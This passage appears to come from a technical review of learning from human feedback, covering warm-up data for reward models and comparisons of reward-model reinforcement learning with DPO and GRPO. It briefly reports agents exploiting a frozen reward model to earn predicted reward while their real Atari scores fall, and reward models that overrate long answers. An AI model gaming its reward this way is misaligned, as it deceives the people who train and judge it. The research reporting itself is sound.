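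COACH has no reward to normalise, but it multiplies each piece of feedback by a step size, so doubling the feedback has the same effect as doubling the step size. In the earlier two-action example, with a step size of 1, one "good" raised an action's probability from 50% to 73%. With a step size of 4, the same feedback would raise it to 98%, and the agent would rarely try the alternative again. Deep COACH also balances feedback against an entropy bonus. If an interface recorded approval as +10 instead of +1, the engineer would have to change both the step size and the weight of the bonus to get the same behaviour.

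The zero point also matters for COACH, although less than for an agent that adds up rewards. If the agent samples its actions from its policy and the trainer responds to every one, adding a constant to all the feedback makes each update noisier but leaves the average update unchanged, because the extra praise for different actions cancels out over time. But Deep COACH always takes its most probable action, so all the extra praise from a generous trainer reinforces what the agent already does, and only the entropy bonus counteracts this.

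## The data needed before a reward model is useful

A reward model starts with arbitrary weights, so its first scores have nothing to do with what people want, however carefully engineers set their scale. Warm-up is the data and training that a system needs before human judgements can usefully steer the policy. It can include:

- judgements that people make before the policy starts to learn from them
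- unjudged experience, which the agent collects on its own
- demonstrations, in which a person performs the task
- pretraining, in which a network learns to represent images or text without any judgements

Judgements and demonstrations take human time, while unjudged experience and pretraining mostly take computing time. A method can therefore use a great deal of warm-up data and require almost no human time.

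### Why the first comparisons teach so little

People can only compare what the agent does, and an untrained agent does little worth comparing. Suppose that 1% of a random policy's clips show a success. The reward model can learn what success looks like from a pair only if exactly one of the clips shows it, which happens in about 2% of pairs (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). About 10 of 500 comparisons would therefore be useful. If the policy succeeded in 30% of clips, about 210 would be. But the agent needs a good reward model to reach 30%, and training one requires clips of success.

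In some tasks, many comparisons yield no clear preference. Christiano and colleagues warned their contractors that a pendulum-balancing task would produce many ties, because the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many pairs that nobody could judge, because it had swung off the screen. In Atari games where points are rare, the program that generated synthetic judgements often recorded a tie because neither clip contained a score. Ties still carry some information, and they never made up a large majority of the data. Lee and colleagues add that people find random behaviour hard to judge because it is incoherent.

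Training the policy before the reward model has learned anything can make later comparisons less informative. If the reward model's initial weights happen to give standing still the highest score, the policy learns to stand still. The next comparisons then show two robots standing still, and people cannot indicate that they would prefer one that walks.

### The first comparisons on Atari and robot tasks

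Before the policy started learning, Christiano and colleagues collected some comparisons and, on Atari, trained the reward model on them. The 500 initial Atari comparisons were 9% of the total and, at 3 to 5 seconds each, took 25 to 42 minutes of human time. On the robot tasks, the initial comparisons were a larger share, 175 of 700, but took only 9 to 15 minutes.

The contractors also had to warm up by playing each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, because short clips make little sense to someone who doesn't know the rules. The total time this takes depends on the number of contractors rather than the number of comparisons. Ten contractors would spend 50 minutes in total playing a game, which is longer than the initial comparisons take.

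The initial comparisons and the early training of the reward model were modest requirements for a training run that lasted about a day. It is unclear whether the system needed all of this, since none of the ablations used fewer initial comparisons or left out the early training.

### Starting from demonstrations

A person who can do the task can demonstrate it to the agent. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined demonstrations with comparisons on nine games. They argue that comparisons alone convey information slowly, at a few hundred bits per hour. That estimate is plausible. At 4 seconds per comparison, a person makes 900 choices an hour. If each choice could have been predicted with 90% confidence, it carries slightly less than half a bit, which gives a total of just over 400 bits.

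In one method, an expert first plays the game and the policy learns to imitate these demonstrations. A judge then compares clips of the policy's play instead of random play. One version also creates comparisons automatically by matching each clip in the initial pairs with a clip from the demonstrations and labelling the demonstration as better. The 500 initial pairs contain 1,000 clips, so this adds 1,000 comparisons without further human labelling.

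Ibarz and colleagues ran each version with 6,800 comparisons and with a half, a quarter and a sixth of that number, three times each. They report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed for a given level of performance. The saving varied greatly between games:

- In *Q\*bert*, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations produced better play than 6,800 without, a saving of 84%.
- In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents without demonstrations made no progress at all, and in *Hero* extra comparisons did not help them.
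- In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference. In *Enduro* they made the agent worse, probably because the expert played badly.

The "half" figure therefore averages over games where demonstrations are essential and games where they are useless. The main comparison also counts judgements but not the expert's playing time. That time was probably short, since a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, already improved performance significantly. Demonstrations also require someone who can do the task, which is a harder condition to meet. For example, anyone can compare two attempts at a backflip by a one-legged robot, even though nobody can demonstrate one.

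A program made most of the judgements. Contractors judged only in the version with demonstrations, so the experiments don't show how much demonstrations save when the judges are people. The contractors' judgements worked about as well as the program's in most games, but clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, apparently to encourage exploration, but the resulting rewards trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

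### Exploring before anyone judges

PEBBLE, which relabels its replay buffer after each refit, also gives the agent a period of exploration before the first comparisons. For 10,000 steps, the agent ignores the task and earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

reward = log (distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour in the replay buffer)

If that distance is 2, the reward is 0.69. If it is 0.1, because the agent has often been somewhere very similar, the reward is −2.3. The agent therefore visits a wider range of states, and when people start judging, they see more varied clips than a random policy would produce. The phase is short, lasting half the interval between feedback sessions on the walking and running tasks.

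Lee and colleagues tested the quadruped task with and without exploration, using relabelling, 1,400 synthetic comparisons and ten runs for each version. The agent learned faster and reached a higher final performance with exploration. They attribute this to a better reward model. But the policy also keeps what it learned while exploring, and an agent that has already practised moving its legs might learn to walk sooner with any reward model. The ablation doesn't separate these benefits. It also doesn't measure how many comparisons exploration saves, because both versions received the same number.

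The human experiments suggest that the saving could be large. Using PEBBLE, a person taught the one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues used 900. This is weak evidence, since the trainers were the researchers, the two systems differ in several ways, and nobody scored the backflips on a common scale. Still, 50 comparisons take at most about four minutes, and Christiano and colleagues' Atari system would have used ten times as many before its policy started to learn.

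Exploration also depends on a useful measure of distance between states. A robot's joint angles and speeds provide one, but two camera images can differ in thousands of pixels only because a shadow moved. In a large environment, an agent can see many new things in 10,000 steps without finding anything relevant to the task.

### Using poor behaviour as data

Random behaviour is easy to collect and nearly always bad. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use it as free training data. Their method, SDP (sub-optimal data pre-training), has two phases:

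1. A random policy takes 50,000 steps. The system labels every step with the lowest reward the task can give, and trains the reward model by regression to predict that label.
2. The same steps go into the agent's replay buffer with the same labels. The agent then practises briefly, so that the first clips people see differ from the random behaviour.

Some of the labels are wrong, because even a random policy occasionally does something useful. Muslimani and Taylor found that the resulting bias was small. It would be larger if the untrained policy were already fairly good, so the method would be a poor fit for a language model.

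The experiments compared PEBBLE and three other methods that learn from comparisons, each with and without SDP, on nine simulated robot tasks. A program supplied the judgements, and each result averages five runs. SDP significantly improved either final performance or performance averaged over training in 23 of the 36 experiments. The other 13 showed no clear difference, and SDP never made either measure significantly worse. With two measures and a 5% threshold, we would expect chance alone to produce at most about four significant results, so chance does not explain the benefit.

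Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on learning from comparisons and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors. For their own study, they recruited 16 people, some with no background in computing. Each person trained one agent with SDP and one with plain PEBBLE, making 40 comparisons per agent on a pendulum task or 48 on a task that involved swinging up a pole on a cart. On both tasks, the SDP agents did significantly better on at least one of the two measures.

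Each session lasted 1 to 1.5 hours. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 80 to 96 comparisons would take 4 to 8 minutes, so the participants probably spent most of the session waiting for the agents to train. With so few comparisons, asking for even fewer saves little human time unless the agent also learns faster between them.

Muslimani and Taylor did not report how many comparisons SDP saves at equal performance. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with numerical ratings instead of comparisons. With as few as 60 ratings, agents trained with SDP eventually performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. SDP worked worst with 5,000 steps of unjudged data, and about as well with 15,000 as with 50,000.

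### Starting from a neutral reward

An untrained reward model can also hinder learning by arbitrarily giving some states higher rewards than others. Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, mapped the initial rewards in a small grid world where the agent had to reach the far corner. Standard random initialisation methods spread the weights evenly, but the resulting rewards were high in some squares and low in others, in a pattern that changed with the random seed. The agent did much better when the initial rewards happened to favour the goal than when they favoured other squares.

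Verma and Kambhampati remove this element of luck by training the reward model to output the same number, 0.4, for every state the agent visits during 15 episodes of exploration. The model then gives each of any two equally long clips from those states a 50% chance of being preferred, which is the right prediction before anyone has expressed a preference. On a 7 × 7 grid, this gave higher returns than four other ways of setting the initial weights, and more consistent results than all of them except setting every weight to zero. Zero weights also give a uniform reward, but agents trained with them performed poorly, probably because comparisons can't move the weights away from zero in a standard network of this kind.

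The evidence is thin, because each method had only three runs on the smaller grid and a program made the judgements. Verma and Kambhampati did not measure any reduction in the number of comparisons needed. But their procedure is similar to SDP, because both use regression to fit the reward model to a single constant on unjudged data. Muslimani and Taylor interpret this training as teaching the model to recognise bad behaviour. However, the training data at this stage contain no good behaviour, so the model could fit the labels just as well by giving everything the lowest score. Some of SDP's benefit may therefore come from removing accidental preferences, but not all of it, because pretraining the reward model without the second phase worked less well than the full method in an ablation on the walker task with numerical ratings.

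### Language models

The circular problem is much milder for language models. The policy has usually learned from example answers before anyone compares its output, so even its first answers are worth comparing. The reward model also starts from a pretrained language model. Most of the warm-up therefore happens during pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which engineers do whether or not they then train a reward model.

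Early projects used far more comparisons than the Atari experiments. In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on 90,000 synthetic comparisons, and Meta's Llama 2 project of 2023 used 1.5 million open-source comparisons as well as its own. These are the amounts the projects had available, and a reward model may need far fewer comparisons to become useful.

More recent experiments suggest that the first few hundred comparisons produce most of the gain. Taken literally, the √log M formula that Aouad and colleagues proposed in 2026 implies that 600 comparisons deliver about 71% of the best achievable gain from 300,000, as long as the KL allowance is not the limit. Their labels came from a larger reward model, and people make more mistakes, so the figure for human labels is probably lower. In a 2025 experiment by Razin and colleagues, eight handwritten answers were enough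 for a single clear distinction, between agreement and disagreement. Judging whether a legal or medical answer is good involves many such distinctions, some of them subtle.

Even a modest set of human comparisons takes a long time to organise. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data company, in which comparisons arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks are spent calibrating the instructions, and engineers expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of poor quality. They hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert says a smaller contract of this kind costs about $500,000. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 Atari comparisons at $36, though this was for work at the minimum wage, on a task anyone could learn in five minutes.

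Comparisons are also hard to schedule. According to Lambert, they work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so people can't start judging until that model exists. But data companies book their workers weeks or months ahead, so if the model is late, the team may have to pay for comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts.

Many new teams therefore use an existing reward model or ask a language model to judge, instead of collecting human comparisons. For some tasks they can construct the comparisons automatically, for example by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. They can also ask a model for a poem in which every sentence starts with "g", ask again without that condition, and label the first poem as the better response to the stricter prompt.

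Outsiders can't tell how many human comparisons the leading models now use. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series contains the largest recent human datasets released for models. The balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown.

### What direct updates need first

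Direct policy updates don't require training a separate reward model, but they still need the rest of the warm-up. The table applies the same count to both methods.

| System | Judgements collected before the policy starts learning from them | Other warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 500 comparisons | 200 passes of reward-model training |
| PEBBLE, walking and running | 70 or 140 comparisons, depending on the task | 10,000 steps of exploration |
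| Deep TAMER | None | Encoder trained on screens from random play |
| Deep COACH | None | Encoder trained on 10,000 images |
| Language model with a fixed reward model | The full set of comparisons | Pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers, reward-model training |
| Offline DPO | The full set of comparisons | Pretraining, usually fine-tuning on example answers |

A reward model does not in itself require an initial batch of judgements. Deep TAMER has a reward model but starts without such a batch. Its agent acts on the model's predictions from the start, and the trainer sees any mistake and corrects it within seconds. Christiano and colleagues' system needed an initial batch because the policy practised unwatched for long periods, during which a bad reward could do lasting damage.

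Agents that learn from images need an encoder whether they use a reward model or update the policy directly from feedback. Deep COACH's warm-up used 10,000 images, equivalent to nearly three hours of play at the speed of about one step per second that Arumugam and colleagues used with their trainers. Live training took 10 to 15 minutes. But the warm-up took none of the trainer's time, and without a trainer the game could run faster.

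A direct method can even do without a pretrained encoder. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes a different algorithm, also called Deep COACH, in which a person corrects the agent's actions. Its first version required recorded demonstrations and a pretrained encoder. The enhanced version trains the encoder and policy together on data stored during the corrections, so the whole process takes place in one session.

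How much pretraining helps probably depends on how many judgements follow. Ibarz and colleagues gave their system pretrained image layers and found no significant improvement. Even their smallest runs used over a thousand comparisons. They also had millions of game steps, from which a network can learn to interpret the screen. Deep COACH had fewer than 100 feedback signals, too few to train a whole image network.

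DPO needs the same kind of comparisons as a reward model, and usually the same fine-tuning beforehand. It saves the computing time of the reward-model stage, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to need fewer human judgements. Only online DPO can start with a small batch of comparisons and collect more where the policy proves weak.

### Spreading the cost over several policies

Engineers can reuse a finished reward model to train other policies, which reduces the number of judgements needed per policy. If 6,800 comparisons serve ten policies, that is 680 per policy.

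A trained reward model can be reused only if it remains reliable for the new agent. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model from their best run on each game and using it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents had a fully trained reward model from the first step, but they did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning. Starting with an immature reward model therefore did little harm in these games. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did far worse because they found ways to earn predicted reward while lowering their real score. When people kept judging during training, they could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common.

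A safer plan is to reuse the reward model and collect some new comparisons for each agent. If the first agent needs 6,800 comparisons and each of the next nine needs 500, the average is 1,130, still more than 80% below 6,800. The 500 is only illustrative, and nobody in these studies measured how many new comparisons a reused model needs.

The need for new data also depends on the range of tasks a reward model covers. A reward model for *Pong* is no use for *Breakout*, so each new game needs its own warm-up. A language reward model can score answers to many kinds of prompt, so a team with no comparisons of its own may want to use an existing one.

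Direct methods can reuse less. Feedback in COACH compares an action with one particular agent's usual behaviour, so praise given to a less skilled agent would mislead a more skilled one. The encoder can be reused, however. Arumugam and colleagues kept theirs frozen partly so that it could serve several tasks in the same environment, with only the trainer's feedback changing. With DPO, an engineer can train a second model on the stored comparisons, but the answers in them will be less like the second model's own, and Lambert considers such comparisons less useful.

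## Which route does better, in theory and in experiments

DPO and a separate reward model can learn from the same comparisons. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses error bounds to study which makes better use of them. These bounds are formulas for how far a policy may fall short of the best one after training on a given number of comparisons.

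### Error bounds for the two routes

Nika and colleagues describe each answer by a list of numbers, its features. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and lies between 0 and 1. They also assume that the log of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of d_P features, plus a constant for each prompt. People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and training always finds the exact optimum. With n comparisons, the average reward lost to estimation error then scales as

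- √(d_R/n) with a reward model
- d_P/(βn) with DPO

Both routes also lose some reward to the KL penalty. That loss is at most β times the KL divergence between the reward-maximising policy and the reference policy.

The table gives the two estimation terms for a few cases, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Comparisons (n) | d_R | d_P | β | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
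| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

With 10,000 comparisons and 100 features for each route, the two routes are level. If the policy needs 1,000 features, DPO's term rises to 1. A term that large guarantees nothing, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no policy can lose more than 1. Raising β to √(d_P/n), about 0.32, lowers the term to 0.32, but the stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. If the reward-maximising policy is 1 nat away, the limit on the reward lost to this restriction rises from 0.1 to 0.32.

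If the reward and the policy use the same features, both routes fit the same regression. DPO's weights are then the reward model's weights divided by β, plus those of the reference policy, so the two routes produce the same policy. A difference between the formulas at equal dimensions must therefore come from the analysis rather than the methods. This casts doubt on Nika and colleagues' conclusion that DPO does better when comparisons are plentiful, which the last row seems to support. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, also find no difference in the number of comparisons needed in this simple linear setting.

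The dependence on dimension is more believable, because a policy that is more complicated than the reward has more to learn from the same comparisons. But we can't use the formulas to estimate how much this matters for a language model. With a billion weights and 100,000 comparisons, the reward-model term would be 100, far above the largest possible loss.

Nika and colleagues also consider the case where no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward. If the best available sum is wrong by up to ε, the bound for the reward-model route grows by 2ε, however many comparisons people make. With ε = 0.05 this adds 0.1, as much as the estimation term in the first row. DPO's extra term shrinks with β, so engineers can reduce it by lowering β as comparisons accumulate.

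This result assumes that the policy's features suit the best policy but the reward's features don't suit the reward. That could happen with a small reward model and a large policy, but it seems less likely when both start from the same language model. The result also compares only upper limits on the loss, so it doesn't prove which route has the higher loss.

### When one of the networks is too limited

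Shi and colleagues drop the assumption that the networks can represent what they need to learn. They first assume unlimited comparisons and exact training, so that only the limits of the networks matter. They score policies by the true reward minus the KL penalty, which both routes are meant to maximise, whereas Nika and colleagues used the reward alone.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
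|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Reward model at least as good | Either can win |

A small example shows why a limited policy does better with a reward model. Suppose a prompt has three answers, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards of 6 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. The policy is limited in that it must give A and C the same probability. Their average reward is 2, so with β = 1 the best available policy makes each of them e², or about 7.4, times as likely as B. Reinforcement learning with the correct reward finds this policy.

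DPO learns from choices instead. People prefer A to B 99.8% of the time and C to B 12% of the time. These average 56%, so the best fit makes A and C each only 1.3 times as likely as B. A's large reward has little effect on the fit because a choice percentage can't rise above 100%.

If the reward model is the network that can't distinguish A from C, it scores them equally, and reinforcement learning gets no signal to separate them. DPO with a capable policy can still separate them. When both networks are limited in exactly the same way, the two routes perform equally well, although online DPO can beat both in some cases. But fresh answers don't always help a limited policy. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO does no better than offline DPO and worse than the reward-model route.

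They argue that a policy is more likely to be too limited than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy has to choose each token before the rest of the answer exists, so the right probability for an opening word depends on the rewards of all the answers that begin with it.

#### Fewer comparisons for a simple reward

Shi and colleagues find that reward models have a further advantage when comparisons are limited and only a few features matter to people. Their proof uses two-token answers and a reward that depends on k of the first token's d features. With n comparisons, the squared error in the differences between rewards scales as (k log d)/n for a reward model restricted to k features, and as d/n for DPO.

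Suppose that 10 of 1,000 features matter and that there are a million comparisons. The reward model's error is about 0.00007 and DPO's is 0.001, some 14 times larger. But the reward model gets this error by picking the best 10 features, which means searching an impractical number of combinations. A practical method, which penalises large weights, is only proven to keep the error within √(k log d/n), or 0.008, which is worse than DPO's. The proof that DPO can't beat d/n also needs roughly d² comparisons, a million in this case. The theorem therefore establishes an advantage only for an estimator that is impractical to run at this size. A neural network might find simple rewards without such a search, but that is a separate assumption.

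Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of comparisons about safety and quality. They repeated each experiment three times. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Another reward model's scores served as the true reward. The reward-model route did better with a limited policy, and online DPO did better with a limited reward model. Online DPO also did better when both were limited, which they attribute to the weakness of their reward model.

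In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model learned more from small samples than DPO's implicit reward did. This fits the theory, though it doesn't confirm that the number of relevant features is the reason.

### Why a reward model can help without adding information

A reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons it was trained on, so its labels for new answers add no human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why training on those labels would ever work better than training on the comparisons directly.

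In theory, learning a reward model first and updating the policy directly should do equally well under ideal conditions. Both routes provably produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and every stage of training finds its optimum. This holds however few comparisons there are. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the policy network can represent the optimum.

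Experiments contradict this prediction. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO's loss for both routes so that the learning algorithm could not explain any difference. In offline DPO, the policy learned directly from human comparisons. In online DPO, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the policy learned from the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the summaries. Averaged over three runs, online DPO won about 10 to 12 percentage points more often than offline DPO, and the gap stayed roughly constant with only a fraction of the comparisons.

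They then tested several explanations:

- Extra training does not account for the gap, because both versions took the same number of steps from the same starting model.
- More data doesn't seem to either. Adding new posts nearly tripled the online training set and barely improved the summaries.
- A more varied set of comparisons isn't necessary. Online DPO still improved an offline DPO policy when every comparison came from the fine-tuned starting model.

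Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation, which is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, there may be enough comparisons to learn a good reward but too few to learn a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that do well under a simple reward. On this account, computation makes up for the missing comparisons, even though it adds no information about what people prefer.

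In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at choosing the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy. They also predicted that the gap would close if writing were no harder than judging. With two-word summaries, online DPO gained only about 1 percentage point. When they rewarded summaries for sharing words with a human-written one, online DPO gained nothing.

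The results of these tests could have other explanations. The reward model in the word-matching test never receives the human-written summary, so it may have been too inaccurate to help. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement, and GPT-4o, rather than people, compared them.

In Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, DPO's implicit reward scored routes at least as accurately as a separate reward model did. So a directly trained policy is not always poor at scoring answers that are hard to write. But the policy could not produce valid routes itself, which is consistent with the idea that a policy needs training on its own attempts as well as on comparisons.

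### The 2024 comparisons

According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that carefully tuned PPO beats DPO, while Ivison and colleagues found the same year that DPO can match PPO when the comparisons are good enough. In the second study, better data improved results by up to 8%, while replacing DPO with PPO improved them by 2.5%.

Those two percentages show how easily a difference in data can hide a difference between algorithms when each paper trains on its own comparisons. Data won't necessarily matter about three times as much as the algorithm in other experiments, because the gain from better data depends on how bad the worst dataset was.

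Shi and colleagues suggest that differences in reward quality help to explain the mixed results. In Xu and colleagues' tests of Llama models on safety and programming tasks, PPO beat DPO when it had a perfect reward signal. Programming tasks can provide one, because a program can run the code. PPO also won in Ivison and colleagues' tests of Tülu 2 models when it had a good reward model. But in the original DPO experiments, PPO lost in a test where its reward model came from GPT-2 Large and had received little training. Shi and colleagues' interpretation of these three results is plausible, but they based it on published tables, in which the models and tasks also differ.

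### Fresh answers or a better algorithm?

PPO differs from offline DPO in several ways: it uses a separate reward model, a different loss and new answers sampled continually from the current policy. Comparing the two methods therefore does not isolate the effect of any one difference. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of the loss and the new answers by giving every method the same source of rewards.

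Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks. For chat, the public reward model Athene-RM-8B scored answers to prompts from real ChatGPT users. For mathematics, a program compared final answers with an answer key. DPO learned from pairs of answers chosen using these scores, and GRPO used the scores directly. They also varied how often DPO received answers from an updated policy.

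The table shows the results. GPT-4o judged both chat benchmarks, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length. The Math500 figures are the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | Who writes the training answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | The starting model | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO | A copy of the policy, refreshed every 10 updates | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
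| Online DPO | The current policy | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | The current policy | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Online DPO, which trains on fresh answers from the policy, scored 23 points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval and 12 points higher on Arena-Hard. Replacing online DPO with GRPO lowered one chat score by about 4 points and raised the other by about 4, and the two methods were level in mathematics. Much of the advantage that people credit to reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from training on the policy's own latest answers, which direct updates can also use.

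In chat, however, every method in the table depends on a separate reward model, including offline DPO, which learned from pairs that Athene-RM-8B had chosen. The experiment shows that engineers can replace the reinforcement-learning algorithm, but not that they can do without a reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues also used the same reward model to select the best version of each policy, which may have favoured methods that produce the kind of answers it scores highly. Answers grew longer during online chat training because the reward model tends to overrate long answers.

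Lin and colleagues' online DPO experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a separate reward model, because both of the rewards it tested were learned from the same comparisons. Fresh answers helped a little when the policy's implicit reward scored them, and more when a separate reward model did. However, the experiment used only one small model.

In one of Swamy and colleagues' tests, where the comparisons came from the fine-tuned starting model, using a reward model to label more answers from that same model worked about as well as offline DPO. The reward model improved results only when it labelled answers from a policy that had already been through DPO. This suggests that a reward model's labels are most useful once the policy has moved away from the original comparisons, but not so far that the reward model becomes unreliable.

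The source of the reward can matter more than the algorithm or how recently the model generated the answers. After online DPO on chat alone, Lanchantin and colleagues' model solved 35.0% of the Math500 problems, 12 percentage points fewer than before training. Training on chat and mathematics together raised the score to 57.3% and kept most or all of the gains in chat. Switching between DPO and GRPO changed the mathematics score much less.

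### Model size, tuning and compute

Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model, so their results don't show whether the ranking depends on model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using shared code for loading data and models. The task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers, so the results don't measure how well the algorithms learn from human feedback.

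SGRPO is a version of GRPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and divides each answer's log-probability by its length. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with supervised training on correct solutions for comparison.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised training | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
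| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | Not tested |

In Li's study, online reinforcement learning beat DPO by 9 points at 1.5 billion parameters but did slightly worse at 0.5 billion. Li did not test it on the larger models, so the study can't show how its advantage changes at those sizes. SimPO was the weakest of the preference methods on small models but the strongest at 7 billion. This dependence on size casts some doubt on the advice in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, which recommends SimPO to most engineers with moderate computing power.

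Li attributes SimPO's reversal to model size. The training method could also explain it, because the 7-billion-parameter models were trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, while the smaller models in the table had all their weights trained. A test at 3 billion parameters found little difference between the two methods. This supports Li's explanation, but the methods could still differ at 7 billion.

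Some of the differences also reflect how models format their answers, so an algorithm that teaches a model the expected format can appear to improve its mathematics much more than it does. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% when the marking program required an exact format and 62.9% when it did not. Five methods that differed by 19 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters finished within about half a point of one another on MATH, a harder set of problems.

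Li also trained 20 versions of DPO five times each at 1.5 billion parameters. None was significantly better than the original after correcting for the number of tests, and SimPO was significantly worse. These results are a good reason not to expect much from small changes to the loss, but they are weaker evidence that such changes have no effect, since the best variant led by 4 points and still failed the strict test.

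#### Who gets the careful tuning

Researchers can easily make one method look better by tuning it more than the other. Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO extensively, and their version scored much higher than those in earlier papers. Online DPO still scored higher with the same settings, which makes the gap more convincing than one measured against a poorly tuned baseline.

DPO is sometimes hard to run despite its simple loss. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw online DPO training suddenly diverge, and stabilised it by changing the optimiser's epsilon parameter, which limits the size of updates when gradients are small. Refreshing the answer-writing policy only once every 100 updates was too unstable on chat prompts with their settings, but on mathematics this interval worked as well as constant refreshing.

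According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), engineers using PPO have to coordinate four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* puts the training cost of PPO at 4 to 8 times that of direct methods.

#### What a fair budget would look like

An experiment that gives both routes the same preference comparisons but lets PPO use several times as much computing doesn't show which does better on an equal total budget, because a team using DPO could spend the difference on a larger model, more tuning or more comparisons. In Li's experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems before this training than any 1.5-billion-parameter model did after it. The larger model also costs more to run for as long as people use it, so a fair budget would have to include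 that cost.

Semi-online DPO is a cheaper way to get fresh answers because the policy that generates them stays fixed for several updates, so many machines can work in parallel without waiting for each update. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, this reduced accuracy little or not at all. On Arena-Hard, it lowered the score by about 7 points when the generating policy was refreshed every 10 updates, and by almost nothing when it was refreshed every 5. Lanchantin and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal cost, so the saving in money or time is unmeasured.

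### What developers use

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* reports that practitioners mostly use DPO with clean, high-quality comparisons to refine models that are already well trained. It attributes this to the risk that wrong labels will distort a DPO policy, which it describes as the main obstacle to replacing PPO with DPO on large, noisy datasets. But a reward model learns from the same wrong labels, so the argument is incomplete without evidence that the reward-model route tolerates them better.

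Swamy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers of the most capable models almost always train a reward model and then use it for online learning. Their examples, from technical reports of 2023 and 2024, include Llama 3, but Meta used DPO for its Instruct version, so the two routes are less distinct in practice than in theory.

Some recipes combine direct policy updates with reinforcement learning. Lanchantin and colleagues note that, besides DPO, Tülu 3 used online reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The combination makes sense because there is no answer key for judging which of two essays is better, while a learned reward model adds little when a mathematics answer can be checked exactly.

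DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, made GRPO popular. Its developers applied GRPO on a large scale to problems with checkable answers, and also trained the model on tasks without such answers. Lanchantin and colleagues cite the project among the evidence that learned reward models can lead to reward hacking and poor results on checkable tasks. Training on checkable problems is online reinforcement learning without a learned reward model, so its success is weak evidence on whether learning a reward model makes better use of human comparisons than DPO does.

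Cursor could use direct updates for its code suggestions because its users supply fresh judgements all day, so the same choice may not suit a laboratory that pays for each comparison.

Such choices show what developers found workable with their own data, staff and hardware. They are weak evidence that one route is better, because companies rarely publish results from training the same model both ways.

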